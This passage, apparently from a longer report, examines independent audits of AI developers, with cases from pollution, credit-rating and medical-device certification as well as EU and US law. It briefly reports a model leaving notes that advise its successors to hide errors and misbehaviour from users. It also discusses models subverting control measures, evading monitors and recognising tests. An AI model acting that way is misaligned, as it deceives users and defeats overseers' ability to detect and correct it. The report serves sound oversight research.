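On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised employee-like access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers think the November programme falls far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages, where colleagues discuss their work.

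Her complaint points to a weakness in the right to request more access, because an evaluator can't ask for a log it doesn't know exists. Employees can tell an evaluator what it is missing. But Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee it hasn't approved in advance.

The evaluators also can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally attests to it or they can establish it independently. Suppose an evaluator worked on M under the same rules, and a tester mentioned an unreported run in which M complied with 3% of requests. The evaluator could look for the run in the logs and publish the figure if it was there. Otherwise it would have to ask the developer to confirm the run. If the developer declined, the evaluator could say that it had asked for a statement and not received one, and explain how this limited its conclusions. Readers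 would learn that something was unresolved, but probably not that M had complied with 3% of requests in an unreported run.

Parts of this rule are reasonable, because employees can be mistaken and a remark over lunch is weak evidence for a published accusation. But evaluators could handle that risk by seeking confirmation themselves, without giving the company control over whom they meet.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that they have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. These options would help an evaluator who already knows whom to ask for, but they do less for an employee who wants to raise something without the employer knowing. METR's proposal for private interviews would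 help that employee.

Mowshowitz gives OpenAI credit for choosing credible partners when nobody forced it to, but agrees that it hasn't met Altman's commitment. He notes that the company's announcement linked the programme to the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement that several AI companies signed in September, and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. This looks to him like a retreat, though he hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access.

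Concern about employees' freedom to talk had grown after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they alleged that the company had punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. He said "talking to METR was my job" and believed the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said the company accused him of speaking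 too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

OpenAI gives a different account. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and a breach of trust beyond what the three described in their letter. It said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that it has never dismissed anyone for doing so. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, cited people familiar with the matter in reporting that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

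Outsiders can't settle this on the public evidence. OpenAI has not published what its investigation found and says it generally keeps employment matters private. The researchers deny wrongdoing, but they may not be able to describe everything they discussed with outsiders. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. That hasn't happened so far, since METR was among the four organisations that signed in November.

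Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, cautious employees might now give outside evaluators shorter answers. They have seen three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute that involved contact with evaluators, and at least one of the three says he doesn't know what he did wrong. An evaluator couldn't easily notice the change, because an employee who knows nothing and one who is afraid to speak may both say they have nothing to add. Clear written rules about what employees may share would help both sides, because staff would know what they could safely say and the company could point to the rule that somebody had broken.

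### Assessing one claim at a time

Apollo's assessment takes specific claims and examines the evidence for each one. The claims concern subversion, meaning attempts by a model to get around the measures that keep it, or its successors, under human control:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not bring it out.
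3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. If a model did reason about subversion, the reasoning would be detectable.

Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the remaining claims. Each will give the methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions Apollo couldn't assess. A reader could then accept the finding on training, for example, while regarding the claim about internal use as unproven.

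The claims need different evidence. To judge the incentives, Apollo will get relevant code and datasets, and reinforcement learning records that include the models' available reasoning and the rewards they received. It can also query checkpoints from partway through training. According to UA.News, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol began, during training, to leave notes advising future versions of itself to hide errors and misbehaviour from users. With the training records, an evaluator could check whether such notes had earned the model higher rewards, and whether later checkpoints wrote more of them.

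The claim about internal use is harder to establish because it says that something never happened. Suppose that a developer's staff have used a model in a million sessions, and an evaluator reads 3,000 of them, chosen at random, without finding an attempt at subversion. The highest rate *p* that would still leave a 5% chance of finding nothing satisfies

(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05

which gives *p* ≈ 0.1%. The sample is therefore compatible with about 1,000 attempts among the million sessions. That may be a useful upper limit, but it is a long way from none. If the developer chose the 3,000 sessions, the calculation wouldn't apply at all.

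The calculation also assumes that the evaluator recognises every subversion attempt it reads. If it would notice only half, the limit rises to about 2,000. The third claim therefore depends on the fourth, because an evaluator that hadn't established that subversive reasoning is detectable couldn't conclude much from finding none. Automated monitors could search all the sessions instead of a sample, but then the evaluator would need to know how much they miss.

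For the second claim, the evaluator has to consider whether the model recognised the tests. Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal workings to judge this, because a model may suspect a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. With that access, researchers can try changing the model's internal activity during a test to see whether its behaviour changes. OpenAI recently found that models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in its comparable tests, which is the opposite of what people usually fear. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests may have been useful for comparing models. But they gave the wrong rate, and a claim like M's "fewer than 1%" depends on the rate.

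Apollo holds that independent assessors need the same access as an employee, including all relevant data, logs and documents, even when a developer would like to hide something unfavourable. TecnoAndroid gives an example from John Steidley of Palisade Research, who argues that outsiders need this access to determine whether a company trained a model specifically to do well on a test of whether it resists being shut down. Outsiders can see a good score, but they can't tell how the model earned it without the training data and test logs.

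The pilot gives Apollo less access, limited to agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold information just because it is unfavourable, but that promise is hard to enforce because an evaluator who can't see a document can't judge why the company withheld it. A trusted person outside both organisations could read the disputed documents and report whether the stated reason is genuine. Transluce's terms come closest to this, since they let it take access disputes to the board committee, though that committee belongs to the foundation behind OpenAI.

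Full access wouldn't remove the problem of generalising from tests. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies AI evaluations, adds that the difficulty grows as evaluators move from a single model to a system with tools, and then to several agents working together, because each step adds sources of variation. An evaluator with access to every log at M's developer could establish that M-3 complied with 8 of 1,000 requests in September, and that nobody had hidden a worse run. To estimate how often M complies when a customer connects it to a search tool and three other agents, the evaluator would need to test that arrangement, which the developer may never have seen.

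## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

Even an auditor with access to every log may hesitate to publish a bad result if the developer is also its customer. Suppose that M's developer hires a firm to audit its claim. The argument that this arrangement skews the result has four premises:

1. The developer can choose among several auditors and can replace the one it has.
2. The developer prefers a favourable report and can guess which auditors are likely to write one.
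3. Auditors want to be hired again, by this developer or by others.
4. An auditor expects to lose less from a false favourable report than from an honest unfavourable one.

The first three describe most commercial audits, so the dispute is mainly about the fourth. An auditor that issues a false report can lose its reputation or licence, or be sued, but only if somebody exposes the report. Suppose, for illustration, that an honest unfavourable report would lose the auditor $5 million in future fees, while a false favourable one would have a 10% chance of exposure, which would cost it $20 million. The expected cost of the false report is then 10% × $20 million = $2 million, less than the cost of the honest one. If the chance of exposure were 30%, the expected cost would rise to $6 million, and the honest report would cost the auditor less.

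Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) point out in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that when audited firms hire their own auditors, a reputation for leniency can win an auditor customers. They also cite psychological research suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests can't remain impartial, so audits can be biased even if nobody lies on purpose.

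### The Gujarat experiment

The same paper contains the best causal evidence, from a two-year experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to hire auditors to measure their emissions. The written rules were strict. Auditors needed a certificate from the state regulator and could lose it for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were therefore probably skipping some measurements.

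The researchers and the regulator changed the rules for about half of 473 plants, which they picked at random:

- A lottery decided which auditor each plant got.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

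The colleges also visited some of the plants under the old rules for comparison. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the backchecks found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the backcheck readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings under the old rules falsely showed compliance.

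The new rules cut such false readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. This suggests that the arrangement, rather than the honesty of particular auditors, explains the drop in false readings.

The plants also polluted less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network to which Duflo and her co-authors belong. Almost all of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator enforced the limit. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% where the excess was small.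 More truthful audits therefore changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

Because the four changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution under the new rules jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers hadn't randomised its timing. They think higher pay without checks would have achieved little. They also warn that the backcheckers might collude with the auditors over a longer period. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state, using software that gives auditors and officials no choice. J-PAL describes the larger scheme but gives no figures for the accuracy of its audits.

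### How far the result carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. M is in one respect easier to backcheck than a factory, because a factory's emissions vary from day to day while M-3 stays the same. A second evaluator can therefore send M-3 the same requests under the same settings and expose a false count.

A recount is less useful if the auditor was lenient but made no errors. An auditor who wants to please the developer can, without falsifying anything, accept a scoring rule that ignores M's partial answers. A claim that M's safeguards are "adequate" leaves even more room for leniency.

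Carbon credits may be a closer parallel to AI than chimney emissions are, because auditors must judge how much carbon a project saves compared with what would have happened without it. In Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025), Cynthia Giles argues that auditors paid by project developers might interpret evidence in their clients' favour without consciously deciding to. Verra, a registry that certifies such projects, rejects this criticism in *Beyond the headlines*. It says that whoever seeks certification pays for the audit in virtually every regulated industry, and that independence depends on oversight of auditors rather than on who pays them. Verra has an interest in defending its system, but its point is partly consistent with the Gujarat result, since the new rules there included much more oversight. But those rules also took away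 the plants' choice of auditor, and nobody knows whether the oversight would have been enough on its own.

AI also has far fewer auditors. In the first year of the experiment, 42 firms audited the Gujarat plants. In the January 2026 paper that proposed the four assurance levels, Brundage and colleagues estimated that organisations specialising in outside safety evaluation of leading AI systems had only a few hundred full-time employees focused on that work. Most private evaluators specialise in particular areas, such as deception or biology. If three auditors were qualified to examine M and one was lenient, a developer free to choose could pick the lenient one every time, while a lottery would pick it a third of the time. If only one auditor were qualified, a lottery would pick the same auditor as the developer.

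### Rating agencies and Arthur Andersen

Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks bundled loans into securities and paid credit-rating agencies to grade them. Scholl writes in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that when an agency's employee thought a bundle didn't deserve the top grade, the bank went to a more compliant competitor. The agencies had government certification, but the penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened their survival. An agency that refused to take part would have lost customers immediately.

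Duflo and colleagues summarise two studies of rating agencies that fit this account. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of complex bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the gap between the two predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The rated companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies probably had more business at stake. Neither study was an experiment like the one in Gujarat, so other explanations are harder to rule out.

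Arthur Andersen audited Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, note that Andersen also earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, and say it looked the other way to avoid upsetting a valuable client. That is plausible, but a single case can't show that the fees were the cause. Andersen lost its other clients because of the damage to its reputation, but only after Enron's investors and employees had lost their money.

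In 2002 the United States created an oversight body for the auditors of public companies and limited the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audit. Three former heads of the US securities regulator called for companies to change auditors at regular intervals, but Congress didn't require it. Companies continued to choose and pay their auditors.

### Unpaid evaluators still need access

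According to Brundage and colleagues, AI evaluators are generally funded by a mix of philanthropy and payments from AI companies. Some refuse the payments. METR took no money from OpenAI for its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and says this is its standard policy. It has large donors instead. PulseAugur's *METR and RAND receive $38M from Audacious Project for AI safety evaluations*, an undated AI-generated summary, puts METR's share of the $38 million grant at about $17 million. Transluce also charges OpenAI nothing, but OpenAI provides it with computing power that it would otherwise have to buy or do without.

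Donors can have interests too. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) lists the funders of AVERI, the institute that Miles Brundage founded to promote audits of AI companies. The funders include an AI insurer, which could gain business if audits became common, and current and former employees of the leading AI companies. Brundage says these employees "would love to see more accountability". That may well be true, though some may own shares in the companies. A donor usually has less influence over a particular finding than a client does, because the report isn't about the donor.

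An evaluator that takes no money can still depend on the developer for access. Suppose M's evaluator works for free but hopes to test M-4 next spring. If its report on M-3 embarrasses the developer, the developer can invite a different evaluator. The first evaluator would lose the work that its donors support and its researchers joined to do. Brundage and colleagues describe this as implicit pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardise future access. Mandatory audits and standard terms reduce similar pressures in other industries, but AI developers mostly take part in audits voluntarily.

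The pressure could also affect which questions an evaluator asks. According to Redwood Research, its agreement with OpenAI limited the Hugging Face investigation to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. Three people with six days on site could not have covered everything, and they stated the limits openly. But a developer that can negotiate the scope could keep an evaluator away from the weakest part of its system without influencing any of the findings.

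Nobody has rechecked AI evaluators' findings as the researchers did with auditors' findings in Gujarat, so the size of this bias is unknown. Some evidence suggests that evaluators can resist it. METR publicly criticised part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and in October Anthropic gave METR much deeper access.

### Four ways to change the arrangement

| Arrangement | Who chooses M's auditor | Who pays | Main weakness |
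|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | The fund | Developers, through the fund | A voluntary contributor can leave |
| Public assignment | A public body, perhaps by lottery | Developers, at a fixed rate | There are few qualified auditors |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | The developer, through its premium | The insurer's losses have a limit |
| Competing licensed verifiers | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | The developer can pick the most lenient |

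Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies each pay about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. By their 2025 estimate, this would raise $10 million to $50 million from each leading company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and move them to a different company after a set period. A developer could no longer punish an assessor by withholding its fee, but could still refuse it access. If contributions were voluntary, the fund's managers might also hesitate to upset a large contributor.

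Having a public body assign the auditor is closest to what worked in Gujarat. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) recommends something similar for carbon credits, such as choosing auditors at random from a qualified pool. For AI, the public body would also need the power to make developers give its chosen auditor access.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* prefers compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that believes a false claim about M charges too little and then has to pay for the harm, so it has a financial reason to want an accurate assessment. Insurers can also make their customers safer. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, gives the example of Philadelphia's first fire insurance mutual, founded in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick. Trout and Dattani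 work for an AI insurer.

Insurers may not yet be able to do this job for AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says they can't see which models their customers run or whether the promised controls exist, so they can't price the risk. It adds that insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature. If M's policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer also has little reason to look for the worst dangers, because it loses the same amount whether M causes $1 billion of damage or $50 billion. The insurer would care about M's compliance rate only if harmful answers led to claims it had to pay.

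### The dispute over competing verifiers

The fourth arrangement has attracted the most political support. In 2023, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a version in which governments license private regulators and AI developers pay those regulators to oversee them. Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit, promotes a related model, and some current bills draw on it. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which the government sets the safety outcomes it wants, and licensed "independent verification organisations" compete to check whether AI systems achieve them. Developers who volunteer for these checks get a mark of trust and more legal certainty. Supporters argue that private experts understand the technology better than officials do, and that competition will lead those experts to improve their tests.

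Scholl objects that the verifiers would compete for the developers' business, and so would offer quick, cheap checks that meet the minimum standard. Customers might not demand more, since people outside the deal would bear much of the harm from a dangerous model. Assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from shopping around, but it would remove the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. He adds that Fathom's version leaves out a safeguard from Hadfield and Clark that would let a verifier impose meaningful penalties on a developer without giving up its income.

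Fathom answers that the scheme separates the company that builds a system from the one that tests it and from the government that sets the standard. A member of Fathom compares the scheme to an independent crash test in the Washington Examiner article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, and says that current transparency laws leave developers "grading their own homework". The government could also take away a verifier's licence if its customers failed to meet the standard.

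This answer shows that the model could improve on self-assessment, but it doesn't fully meet Scholl's objection. Gujarat's old system also had official limits and certified auditors who could lose their certificates, yet 29% of the readings falsely showed compliance. Fathom could fairly reply that the regulator there barely reviewed the audits. The threat of losing a licence works only if the government finds bad verification early, preferably before anyone gets hurt.

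A licensing body could look for shaded reports by repeating some of the verifiers' tests, without ending competition. If it rechecked a random 20% of reports, as in Gujarat, a verifier that shaded five reports in a year would have a 1 − 0.8^5 = 67% chance of having at least one of them rechecked. The recheck would catch a false count of M's harmful answers, but it would catch an overly generous scoring rule only if the government had fixed the rule before the test.

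## What does a certificate add, and who checks the certifier?

A government that decides in advance how to count M's partial answers has written a small standard. In many industries, standards are the first step of a ladder that tells outsiders whose word to accept:

1. A standards body writes down what a product or organisation must satisfy.
2. A certifier examines the product or organisation and issues a certificate if it conforms.
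3. An accreditation body examines the certifier and formally recognises it as competent and impartial.
4. A state appoints or recognises the accreditation body, and international agreements let countries accept each other's accreditations.

Each step can go wrong. A standard may set the wrong requirements. Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026) reports on a February panel at which Stephen Clare, who co-led the writing of the International AI Safety Report, called existing tests of AI models narrow and quickly outdated. Hiroki Hibuka, a legal scholar at Kyoto University, added that societies have to debate how much harm they will accept. A standard that allowed M to comply with 1% of harmful requests would reflect a political choice as well as a technical one.

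The certifier may misjudge the evidence, or see only what the developer shows it. An accreditation body usually reads a certifier's files and watches a few of its audits, so it can approve a certifier that is careful only when observed. A state may recognise an accreditation body and then barely supervise it. If other countries accept that body's decisions, its mistakes affect them too, much as DigiNotar's mistakes affected users who had never heard of the company.

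The people on the upper steps check those below them and do not examine M. Accreditation can turn the failure set {certifier 1} into {certifier 1, accreditation body}, but only for faults that the accreditation body would notice. If M's developer deceives a competent and honest certifier, the accreditation body will find nothing wrong with the certifier's work.

### What an ISO certificate would say about M

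The best-known certificate for AI companies is based on ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that two international standards organisations published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to handle AI. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, check its own work through internal audits, and correct the problems it finds. It must also justify leaving out any of the controls listed in an annex to the standard.

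In January 2025, for example, Anthropic announced that the audit firm Schellman had certified its management system under ISO/IEC 42001. Schellman's accreditation came from ANAB, an American accreditation body that takes part in the international recognition agreements.

An invented certificate for M's developer might read: "The AI management system covering the development and release of language models conforms to ISO/IEC 42001. Valid until 30 September 2029." A buyer could reasonably infer that the developer has a written procedure for testing models, that somebody is responsible for it, and that an auditor saw evidence of people following it. This helps against honest mistakes. For instance, an auditor might notice that nobody rereads the transcripts that M's grading model marks as refusals.

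The buyer couldn't infer from the certificate that M complies with fewer than 1% of harmful requests. The standard sets no limit on this rate and lets each organisation decide which risks to accept, so a developer whose own limit was 5% could get the same certificate. The certificate doesn't mention M-3, filter 4 or test set T, and it would remain valid after the developer replaced M-3 with M-4. It doesn't cover the host, which would need its own certificate. A company can also limit the certificate's scope to one division and leave out the team that trains its models.

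The buyer's full claim about M included the words "an accredited body has examined and certified it". If the only certificate were for ISO/IEC 42001, those words would be false, since the certifier would have examined the developer's management and not M. The general rules for certifiers of management systems, ISO/IEC 17021-1, forbid a certified company from putting the certification mark on a product or using it in any way that suggests the product conforms.

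ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for the certifiers who audit against ISO/IEC 42001, including what auditors need to know about AI and how much time they should spend on an audit. An accreditation body can use it to reject a certifier that sends people who have only audited office procedures. However, even a certifier that meets these requirements is auditing a management system, not M. To certify M itself, someone would have to test M-3 against a fixed limit, then return regularly to test whatever the host was serving.

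### The implants that nobody tested

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants. European law required an outside body to approve its quality system before it could sell them, and in 1997 PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German testing and certification company. PIP told TÜV Rheinland that it used an approved medical silicone, but for years it filled many of its implants with a much cheaper industrial silicone.

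According to the EU Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit in advance, and PIP's staff used the warnings to hide the evidence. TÜV Rheinland never examined PIP's business records or had an implant tested.

In March 2010 inspectors from the French medicines regulator visited the factory after reports that PIP's implants were rupturing unusually often, and they found the unapproved silicone. By then several hundred thousand women around the world had received PIP implants. A French court sentenced the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison for fraud. PIP had gone bankrupt, so many of the women sought compensation from TÜV Rheinland instead.

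Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that it wasn't using the approved silicone. TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it too, and that its job was to assess the quality system.

The Court of Justice mostly accepted the certifier's description of its job. It held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But a certifier that had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court held that national law governs when a certifier that failed in its duties must pay patients.

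National courts reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later in 2017. In 2020 it ruled in another case that a certifier could in principle owe patients damages, and sent that case back to a lower court. In France, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared TÜV Rheinland in 2015, but the highest civil court overturned that decision in 2018, and an appeal court in Paris found the company negligent in 2021. Much of the disagreement was over which warning signs the certifier had and what it should have done about them.

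A developer could deceive M's certifier in much the same way. It might run T ten times, discard the nine worst runs, and show the certifier a complete file on the remaining one, with every procedure followed. The computing records would be the equivalent of PIP's invoices, and might show ten times as much use of M as a single run needs. A certifier that reads only the procedures would never see those records. If it did see them, the reasoning in *Schmitt* suggests that it should ask about the other runs, although that judgment concerned medical devices and doesn't bind certifiers of AI companies.

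The EU has since changed its rules for medical devices. A 2017 regulation requires certifiers to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of their products. ISO/IEC 42001 has no equivalent for AI models. An equivalent check on M would involve sending harmful requests to the live service without warning the developer or the host.

### The law in December 2026

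PIP's certifier saw only what PIP showed it, while the regulator could enter the factory and search. AI laws also differ in whether the checker can search for itself or must rely on what the company shows it. The table lists who checks under each of the main rules that the EU, three American states and the White House have adopted.

| Rule | Who appoints the checker | What the checker may see | Who receives the report | What a false statement costs |
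|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, voluntary | Developer | Enough for an adequate evaluation | The Commission's AI Office | Fines under the AI Act, in the next row |
| EU AI Act, in force | Commission, using its own staff or outside experts | Documents and the model itself, including source code | Commission | Developer: up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
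| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Developer | All materials reasonably necessary, without redactions | Developer; redacted copies go to the state and the public | Developer: up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| California SB 813, voluntary | Developer, from a list of designated verifiers | Whatever the contract allows | Whoever the contract names | Verifier: possible loss of designation |
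| California AB 1405, from 2029 | Whoever commissions the audit, from a register | Whatever the contract or another law allows | The audited company | Auditor: possible removal from the register |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | No annual outside audit | – | – | Developer: up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| White House Accord, voluntary | Not fixed by law | Whatever the company agrees to show | Not fixed by law | No penalty under the accord |

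Few of these rules are in force as of December 2026. The Commission has its powers, and California's first law on leading AI developers has applied since January. The Illinois and New York laws take effect on 1 January 2027, and the first Illinois audits are more than a year away.

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause harm on a large scale. A developer can show that it meets these duties by following a Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test such models, in addition to running their own tests. The signatories choose the evaluators and report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

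The code lets a developer skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer looked early for a qualified evaluator and found none. A public call that stays open for 20 working days counts as a sufficient search. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so developers may have good reason to use the second exception. They must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

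Signing the code is optional, and Meta declined, but the act applies to every developer. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and information from developers. If these aren't enough, or if it is investigating a large-scale risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

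A certifier has no comparable power. If M's developer refuses to show a certifier its test logs, the worst consequence is that it doesn't get the certificate. If the developer refuses the Commission access to the model or gives it misleading information, the developer risks a fine. The maximum fine for a developer with €10 billion in annual turnover would be €300 million, or about eleven days of turnover.

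Even with these powers, the Commission can miss problems, because its officials still have to know what to ask for. The French regulator had the power to search PIP's factory throughout the fraud, but it found the silicone only after implants had begun to fail in unusual numbers.

#### Illinois

Illinois SB 315, which Governor Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires an annual third-party audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this independent verification with laws in California, New York and the EU, which have generally asked developers to assess and disclose their own risks. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* also notes that the audit sets Illinois apart from California and New York.

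The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. These rules remove some conflicts of interest, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

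The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act's section on safety frameworks and published reports. The auditor's report, which the lead auditor signs, must explain any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls and describe the information the auditor reviewed.

That section also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who takes the duty seriously might therefore check some of the developer's published claims, which a certifier under ISO/IEC 42001 would have less reason to do. Whether this rule covers the claim about M depends on what the requests in T are about. The act defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes committed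 without human oversight, or a model that escapes control. A false figure could break the law if T contains requests for help with biological weapons, but not if T is about shoplifting and credit-card fraud.

The act exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. If an employee typed 8 instead of 80, there might be no violation, although the buyer would be as misled as by a lie. The penalty for a first deliberate lie is at most $1 million, which a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in within an hour. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, and the act gives customers and injured people no new right to sue. It contains no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report.

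Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy that it has redacted itself. It may remove only what it needs to protect interests such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, and must describe and justify what it removed as far as those interests allow. The attorney general and the state's emergency agency can ask for access to the report, but the act lets the developer redact that version too. Unlike METR at Anthropic, the auditor has no stated right to object publicly.

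#### California

California's *Senate Bill No. 53*, signed in September 2025, prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk, much as the later Illinois act does. It sets civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation but doesn't require an outside audit. Two laws from September 2026 deal with the people who might do such audits.

The first, SB 813, creates the independent verification organisations that Fathom had campaigned for. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives California's Government Operations Agency until the start of 2028 to set criteria for designating these organisations and procedures for removing them. Grounds for removal include conflicts of interest, poor records and material misrepresentations in audit reports.

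A designated organisation must send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its standards, its methods and any relevant changes in its funding. The law doesn't require that report to contain its findings about particular models. If one of these organisations found that M had a compliance rate of 8%, SB 813 would not require it to tell the state or M's customers.

The legislature reduced the weight a certificate would carry in court. An early version of the bill, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have created a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. Somebody harmed by M would have had to prove otherwise, usually without access to the developer's records. At the February panel, Shana Mansbach of Fathom defended a similar presumption, arguing that it would give developers a reason to seek verification and make clear before any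 harm occurs who is liable. The enacted law makes an audit relevant in such a case but not conclusive. Developers therefore gain less from a certificate, but a mistaken one will do less damage to an injured person's case.

The second law covers auditors more generally. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 only auditors on a public register may sell or conduct audits of the AI controls that a company needs to comply with California law. Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct. The agency may investigate and, after giving the auditor a chance to respond or correct the problem, remove it from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

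To register, auditors provide their contact details, any accreditations and a description of their procedures. The law requires audit teams to be competent but doesn't require an examination before registration. The state must publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement. A buyer who finds M's auditor on the register will therefore know who the auditor is and where to complain, but little about how good it is.

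AB 1405 sensibly bars auditors from assessing their own work, and bars anyone who had material responsibility for something at a company from auditing it there for 12 months after leaving. An earlier version also barred auditors from accepting a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, but the final law bars them only from seeking or accepting one during it. Someone could therefore apply to work at M's developer as soon as they finish auditing it. Brundage and colleagues recommended cooling-off periods in both directions.

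The report goes to the audited company. It must list any material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access, which M's buyer would want to know about, but the law doesn't require the company to publish the report.

#### New York and the White House

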